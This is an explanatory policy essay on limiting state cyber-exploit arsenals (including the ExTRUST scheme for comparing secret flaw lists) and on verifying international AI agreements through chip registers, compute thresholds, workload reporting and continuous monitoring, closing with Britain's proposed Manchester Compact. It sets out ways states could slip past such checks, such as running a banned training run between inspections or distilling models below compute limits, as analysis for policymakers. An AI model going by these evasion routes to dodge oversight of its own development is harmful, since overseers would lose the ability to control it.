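International rules barely restrict the flaws that governments keep. In 2015 a group of government experts at the United Nations agreed on 11 voluntary norms, which include a general commitment to handle vulnerabilities responsibly. The norms set no deadlines for disclosure and no conditions for when a state may keep a flaw for spying or war. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is much more specific, but it applies to manufacturers. From 11 September 2026, it requires them to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw in their product. If Norwell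 sold DocketBox in the EU, it would have to report attacks that used the flaw, but an EU government that had found the flaw first could still keep it secret.

Senior figures from more than 50 organisations, including Google, objected that these reports could create a constantly updated collection of unfixed flaws, accessible to many public authorities. Attackers would have reason to steal such a collection, as they would Anthropic's backlog of findings.

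Governments can also reduce arsenals without anyone having to know what is in them, by protecting researchers who report flaws. Since 2017, Polish criminal law has exempted people who break into a system solely to secure it, provided they promptly tell its operator and do no harm. Researchers who feel safe reporting flaws will probably report more of them, which shortens the life of every state's exploits, including Poland's.

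*The State of Cyber Arms Control* (Schulze, 2020) raises the possibility of an international version of the VEP. To decide together which flaws to disclose, states would normally have to tell one another which ones they held, and each could then patch its own systems against the others' exploits. A system called ExTRUST is meant to avoid this.

### How ExTRUST compares secret lists

Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues (2023), in *EXTRUST*, designed a way for states to find out which secret flaws they have in common without revealing the others or having to trust one another. They assume that states know a secret flaw endangers their own systems as well as their enemies', and that a state will be more willing to disclose a flaw if another state already has it, because the exploit is then less dependable and a patch would take the exploit away from everyone.

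The comparison has five steps:

1. Each state writes a standard identifier for every flaw it holds. This gives the type of mistake, the affected product and the name of the function, or section of code, that contains the mistake. For Westland's flaw it might be "buffer overflow, DocketBox, read_title".
2. The state turns each identifier into a hash.
3. The states' computers compare the hashes through multi-party computation, a method that lets several parties calculate a result together without seeing one another's data.
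4. Each state learns which of its own flaws at least one other state also holds, but not which state that is.
5. The states that hold a matching flaw consider disclosing it.

To see how a joint calculation can keep its inputs secret, suppose three states want to know how many exploits they have in total. Westland has 10, which it splits into three random-looking numbers that add up to 10, such as 25, −40 and 25. It keeps one and sends one to each of the other states, which split and share their own counts in the same way. Each state then adds the three numbers it holds and announces the result. The three results add up to the combined total, but no state can work out another's count from the pieces it received. ExTRUST uses a more complicated method because it has to check whether hashes match.

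To report the matches privately, each state enters two secret code words with every flaw. The calculation releases the first word if another state has entered the same flaw and the second if none has. All the states can see the released word, but only the state that entered it knows what it means.

The researchers first tried a simpler shared record in which every state could see all the hashes. Because the number of plausible identifiers is limited, Eastland could have guessed some, calculated their hashes and looked for them in its own copy of the record without anyone noticing. The joint calculation prevents this because no state can run it alone.

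The scheme also hides how many flaws most states hold, because states add dummy entries until all the lists are the same length. But they first have to find the length of the longest list. If only two states take part, the one with the shorter list learns the length of the other list, unless the other state has already added dummies to it.

Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues estimated the running time by having five servers carry out a random calculation of the same size. The table gives their results in minutes.

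| Most flaws held by any state | 2 states | 5 states | 10 states | 15 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 14 | 62 | 146 |
| 500 | 4 | 31 | 134 | 314 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 49 | 210 | 492 |

The comparison takes more than four times as long with ten states as with five, so the system wouldn't suit a very large group. But even the slowest case takes only about eight hours, and states could run the comparison weekly, so speed is unlikely to be the reason the system fails.

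The identifiers are a more serious weakness. Westland might describe the DocketBox mistake as a missing length check and Eastland might call it a buffer overflow. Their hashes would then differ, and ExTRUST would miss the match. Two different buffer overflows in the same function could also get the same identifier. Westland might then disclose a flaw that nobody else had found, so Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues consider false matches worse than missed ones. More detailed identifiers would produce fewer false matches but more missed ones. The researchers did not test whether experts would independently write the same identifier for the same flaw, and left that to future work. If Norwell keeps its code secret, the two agencies may not know what the function is called.

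### How many exploits it would remove

ExTRUST can remove only exploits that states have in common, and nobody has measured how many they share. Suppose Westland and Eastland each hold 138 exploits, and 5 percent of Westland's, about seven, use the same flaws as Eastland's. If their analysts write matching identifiers 60 percent of the time, ExTRUST will find about four. Westland adds 20 exploits a year, so it could replace those four in less than three months. If half of its exploits overlapped with Eastland's, ExTRUST would find about 41, and Westland would need about two years to replace them.

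AI might increase the overlap between two states' lists if both search the same software with similar models. But public researchers use those models too, and might report many of the shared flaws before the states compare lists. ExTRUST would be most useful for flaws that several states find but public researchers don't. It would not affect exploits that only one state has, which are often the most valuable.

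A match does strengthen the case for disclosure. In the earlier VEP example, Westland should disclose a flaw if there is more than a 10 percent chance that an enemy has it. Suppose Westland and nine other states take part, and three of those nine are its enemies. If each of the nine is equally likely to be the source of the match, the chance that an enemy has the flaw is about 33 percent.

But Westland also learns from a match that someone else could disclose the flaw at any time. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, an owner who expects to lose an exploit soon should be willing to use it when less is at stake, so Westland might attack before disclosing the flaw. It could also quietly protect its own ministries and keep the exploit. ExTRUST can't prevent either, and because the system hides which states have a match, the other states wouldn't know whom to blame. Disclosure takes only one willing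 state, though, since any state that holds the flaw can report it to Norwell.

Nothing forces a state to enter its best exploits either. Westland could leave out its iPhone exploit chains and enter only exploits it expects to lose soon. It could also enter guesses about flaws it hasn't found, to learn whether another state has them. The joint calculation makes guessing harder, but it doesn't check that an entry describes a real flaw.

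ExTRUST works well even though exploits expire. It doesn't need an accurate total, states can keep adding entries for new flaws, and an old entry does little harm if Norwell has already fixed the flaw. States also don't have to show their exploits to inspectors.

### If exploits never expired

Some exploits last almost forever, such as the 13 in BUSBY's collection for products that vendors had stopped maintaining. Even if all exploits lasted this long, a treaty would face most of the same obstacles.

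| Obstacle | If exploits never expired |
|---|---|
| Lists go out of date | Mostly solved, since only new exploits would change them |
| Showing an exploit can destroy it | Solved, but an inspector could copy it and use it indefinitely |
| States can hide copies | Remains |
| Equal totals don't mean equal strength | Remains |
| States disagree about what a cyberweapon is | Remains |
| Inspectors would see a state's networks and defences | Remains |
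| Violations are hard to trace and punish | Remains |
| States want to keep spying | Remains, and each exploit would be worth more |

Expiry therefore explains why a count is soon wrong and why a state would refuse to show its exploits to an inspector, but it isn't the main reason states can't agree on limits. If exploits didn't expire, states would also lose one of the most plausible ways to disarm, which is to report flaws so that they get patched. Westland could still tell Norwell about the DocketBox flaw, but Norwell couldn't patch it, and Eastland's ministry would be safe only once it replaced the program.

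## One-off declarations and continuous monitoring in an AI agreement

The New START treaty, in force from 2011 to 2026, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. For most of that time, each side could check the other's numbers. An AI agreement could use similar methods for data centres, which change about as slowly as missile bases. These methods would work much less well for AI models, which can change in a day.

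### How New START kept count

Under New START, each side made a snapshot declaration every six months, stating how many warheads and launchers it had on a given date. Between declarations, each side had to notify the other of most changes within five days. It also had to give at least 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile left its factory, so that the other side's satellites could watch. By 2012 the two sides had exchanged more than 2,300 notifications, or several a day, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*.

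Each missile and bomber also had a unique identifier, like a serial number, which both sides kept in a shared database. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*, a guide for members of the US Congress, explains that inspectors could read these numbers and confirm that everything at a site was supposed to be there. An unlisted missile would be evidence of cheating even if the total was within the limit.

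Each side could make 18 inspections a year at short notice. In up to ten of them, the hosts said how many warheads were on each missile at a base, and the inspectors picked one missile and counted its warheads. Suppose Westland had put extra warheads on one missile in 20. The chance of finding at least one of those missiles would be about 40 percent with ten random checks, and nearly 80 percent with thirty checks over three years.

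Launchers suited this system because satellites could see them and states built few new ones. The Congressional Research Service reports that Russia was adding fewer than ten missiles a year, while the Soviet Union had produced dozens a year in the 1980s. If Westland has 500 missiles and replaces ten a year, the formula used earlier for exploits gives about five years before 10 percent of a list is wrong. Under the original START treaty, American inspectors watched a Russian missile factory continuously, and one found the work monotonous because months could pass without a missile to inspect. New START's negotiators wanted a cheaper and simpler system, so they left out continuous factory monitoring.

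Even so, New START supplemented its twice-yearly figures with notifications that kept them current and inspections that checked their accuracy. The treaty's last years give some idea of how much each side could still tell without inspections. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a research organisation in Washington, Russia rebuffed American attempts to restart inspections in 2022, then suspended the treaty in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine. The United States withheld its own data in response.

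The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) states with high confidence that Russia did not go far above the treaty's limits in 2024, but says it may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. Satellites can photograph missile bases, but they can't show how many warheads are inside a missile.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe the main limits for another year, though without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the United States never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Russia then said it would respect the limits as long as the United States did. Trump wanted a new treaty, and China refused to join nuclear disarmament talks.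 Russia and the United States may have stayed within the old limits, but neither has a legal duty to do so or to let the other check.

### What an AI agreement could declare

The table sorts what states might declare by how quickly it changes.

| What a state declares | How quickly it changes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factories and data centres | Over years | They are large buildings that need specialised equipment |
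| AI chips | Over months or years | They last a few years, but their owners can move them |
| Training runs | Over days or months | The same chips can switch to another job |
| Models | Within days | Anyone with the weights can copy them or train them further |
| Models' abilities | Within hours | A better tool or a bigger budget can raise them |

Suppose Larkmere declares in January that it has two data centres, one training run in progress and a model that solves 40 percent of the tasks in a hacking test. By June, that training run has finished and another has started. Larkmere has also trained the model further and given it a program for testing its own exploits, and the model now solves 70 percent of the tasks. The January declaration is still accurate about the data centres, but its information about the training run and the model's test score is out of date.

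A change of this size is realistic. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished a simulated attack twice as often as the first version, and raising the token limit alone also improved models' results. A declared test score therefore depends partly on how many tokens the tester allowed.

Old lists of exploits and old lists of AI abilities both leave out whatever is new. Many of the exploits on an old list will have stopped working, which partly offsets the omissions when the list is used to estimate a state's strength. But AI models keep their abilities and gain others, so an old declaration of AI abilities will usually make a state look weaker than it is.

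### Why a limit on training compute ages

Since abilities are so hard to declare, many proposals limit compute instead. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty based on such limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt progress towards AI far more capable than people until someone can build it safely. They would prefer to limit abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

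The draft agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²² FLOP. DeepSeek's R1 used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ban would have covered it.

The difficulty is that developers keep finding more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If an ability takes C₀ today, then after t years it takes

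C₀ / 3ᵗ

The table starts with an ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today. It also shows how long the training would take on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the largest group that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored.

| Years from now | Compute for the same ability | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |
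| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |

A few months after that, the training would need less than 10²² FLOP, and nobody would have to report it.

Scher and colleagues would ban much of the research that makes training more efficient. In an emergency, they would also let the head of the treaty's technical body lower the thresholds immediately for 30 days, after which either the United States or China could veto the change. A sudden advance could still come too quickly for these rules to keep up. They cite one estimate that the invention of the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

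Some other proposals set much higher limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give a threshold. Two of those four ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. At a threefold improvement each year, closing that gap would take about six years.

Lowering a threshold keeps it relevant but makes it harder to enforce, because smaller sites can then break the rule. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably spot a data centre with the computing power of at least 10,000 H100s. A site that size uses about 10 megawatts and has distinctive cooling equipment, whereas a data centre with 100 H100s fits inside a 12-metre container. If a dangerous training run needs 100,000 chips today, then at the same rate of progress it would need 10,000 in about two years, 1,000 in about four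 and 100 in a little over six. The detection limit of 10,000 H100s comes from a single analysis of public images, so intelligence agencies may find smaller sites, but concealment would make even large ones harder to find.

Distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers, can pass beneath a compute threshold without any new method. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter student on about 800,000 examples. Suppose these averaged 10,000 tokens each, or 8 billion tokens in all. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter for each token, so one pass through the examples would take

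6 × 32 billion × 8 billion ≈ 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

This is less than a sixth of the reporting threshold that Scher and colleagues propose, and 16 H100s could do it in a little over a day. Training the underlying model took far more compute, but Westland could start with already released weights. Scher and colleagues say that developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and they accept that nobody can stop people from using those with public weights. Their draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models, but the student in this example would use only about 1.5 percent of that.

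A compute limit could still slow progress at the frontier, because someone has to train a teacher model before a student model can learn from it. The limit would do much less to stop more countries from reaching a level that one developer has already reached.

### What the proposed checks would observe

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that states use their declared chips as they say they do, and that no state is using undeclared chips. The main proposals cover different parts of these tasks.

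| Check | What it observes | How often | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Where chips are | Every 90 days, plus notice of transfers | Not as an international system |
| Data-centre inspection | Whether the declared chips are present and unaltered | Continuously | The tools do, but the inspection system doesn't |
| Workload reporting | The purpose, code and data of large training runs | Before and during each run | As a draft |
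| Sensors and network taps | Power use and traffic between chips | Continuously | In research |
| Security features in chips | What a chip has run | Continuously | In basic forms that a state could probably get around |
| Repeated evaluation | What a model can do | After training and after each major change | Yes, but not as a treaty requirement |

The chip register is the part most like New START. In Scher and colleagues' draft, states list every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, with serial numbers where they exist, and update the list at least every 90 days. They give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, and a broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction. If the world's stock of chips doubled each year, a three-month-old list would omit about 16 percent of the chips, so the register also depends on tracking new chips from the factory.

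That may be feasible because few companies make the essential parts. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, and only three firms make the fast memory they need. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that key suppliers register their factories with a central verifier. Existing chips are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by Epoch AI that linked 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to their owners, but identified the buildings for only 15 percent of the total.

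Data centre inspections could borrow from nuclear safeguards. Scher and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency already uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals around the world. A camera can show that nobody has swapped or removed a chip, but not what the chip is calculating.

Workload reporting is meant to fill that gap. Before any training run above 10²² FLOP, a developer would have to give the treaty's technical body the code, supervised access to the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run. Verifiers could later repeat part of the work to see whether they got the same result.

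A developer could still lie about what its chips were doing, and hardware checks are supposed to catch this. With current methods, training a model requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished one, so a device that records their traffic may reveal undeclared training. Changes in power use may help too. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports such measurements on an Nvidia H200 chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to collect raw evidence of how a group of chips is used. Others would decide whether that use is allowed.

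These methods aren't ready for a treaty. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around them until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and colleagues estimate that secure mechanisms inside chips are two to five years away. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), cryptographic proofs of what a developer trained still need research. Whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work are available now, but Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well they would work.

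Of the six checks, only repeated evaluation measures abilities directly. Scher and colleagues would let the technical body request copies of a model during training and pause the run if the copies looked dangerous. But passing a test in March is weak evidence of what the same model can do with better tools in June. Baker and colleagues add that even a reliable test may not measure the right danger.

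### The case for periodic declarations

Periodic declarations cost less than continuous monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts. Many of them may hold no AI chips, but inspectors would need a way to confirm that. The US nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant, and at that rate 1,000 data centres would need 2,000 inspectors. New START allowed each side to list at most 300 inspectors and conduct at most 18 inspections a year.

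Secrecy is a bigger worry with AI than it was with missiles, because an inspector who copies a model's weights can run the model, whereas learning how many warheads a missile carries doesn't let an inspector launch it. Monitoring equipment creates a similar risk if an intruder can get into it. Scher and colleagues would forbid inspectors to remove data from a site. Baker and colleagues want devices that both sides have examined and that reveal only whether a state is following the rules, much as ExTRUST would find shared flaws without revealing the rest. Until such devices exist, a list of chips reveals much less than a permanent inspection team would.

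States may also be more willing to accept limits than to admit inspectors. Russia still promised to respect New START's limits after it stopped the checks. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can concentrate power in whoever controls it, particularly if the same equipment can switch chips off. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the will to adopt the treaty they propose, and suggest starting with measures that build confidence and make AI projects more transparent. A simple register could be one such measure, and would give later inspectors a baseline.

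### The case for continuous monitoring

Training can take much less time than the gap between declarations on any practical schedule. If 16 H100s need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, 10,000 of them could do it in about 28 hours, assuming the work divides perfectly. Larkmere could begin a banned training run the day after an inspection and finish it two days later. Its next 90-day declaration would accurately list the same chips in the same building without revealing the run.

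Late discovery also does more harm than it did under New START. If inspectors came every six months, a state that broke the rules just after a visit could have six months before the next one. The best closed models have recently led open-weight models in cyber ability by four to seven months, so the state could gain or lose a whole lead before anyone noticed. Under New START, a few extra warheads would hardly have changed the balance between two countries with more than a thousand each.

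Westland could also remove extra warheads from its missiles while inspectors watched. If inspectors found a banned AI model, Westland could delete it in front of them and keep a copy elsewhere, and nobody could recall copies that had already left the country. Intervention is therefore most valuable before a training run finishes, so prior approval matters as much as constant observation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that joint monitoring of a data centre's network traffic could make it harder to move weights out improperly.

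Continuous monitoring works only on chips that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten found that the eight proposals focus more on controlling those chips than on finding hidden ones. They consider finding hidden chips the task most likely to become impossible as thresholds fall. Sensors in Larkmere's declared data centres would reveal nothing about a student model that Westland trained on 16 chips in an office.

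An agreement can check different things at different intervals. A quarterly register with notice of transfers is probably adequate for chips, since chip holdings change slowly enough for the methods of New START. Large training runs need approval in advance and continuous checks while they last. Retesting models after each major change would be more useful than testing them on fixed dates. These measures would do little about small distilled models, so for those an agreement would have to rely on developers to protect their models from copying.

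### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

The latest diplomatic proposal is less ambitious than these draft treaties. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact", according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the government will seek this agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law at home.

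The compact would have four parts. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is used for good and kept away from people who would misuse it.

Developers would send incident reports when something happened instead of on a fixed date, somewhat like New START's notifications. The independent checks could include repeated evaluation, and Britain has offered other countries the help of its AI Security Institute. But the announcement sets no limits on chips or training and gives no method for one government to check what another has told it. The compact is therefore easier to accept than a treaty with inspectors, but it protects much less against a government that hides a project.

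Better checks may not be enough to make AI safe either. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. The institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. If these cover incident reports, the reporting deadline will matter, because a month after a model's weights have leaked, it is still possible to warn other countries but too late to recover the weights.
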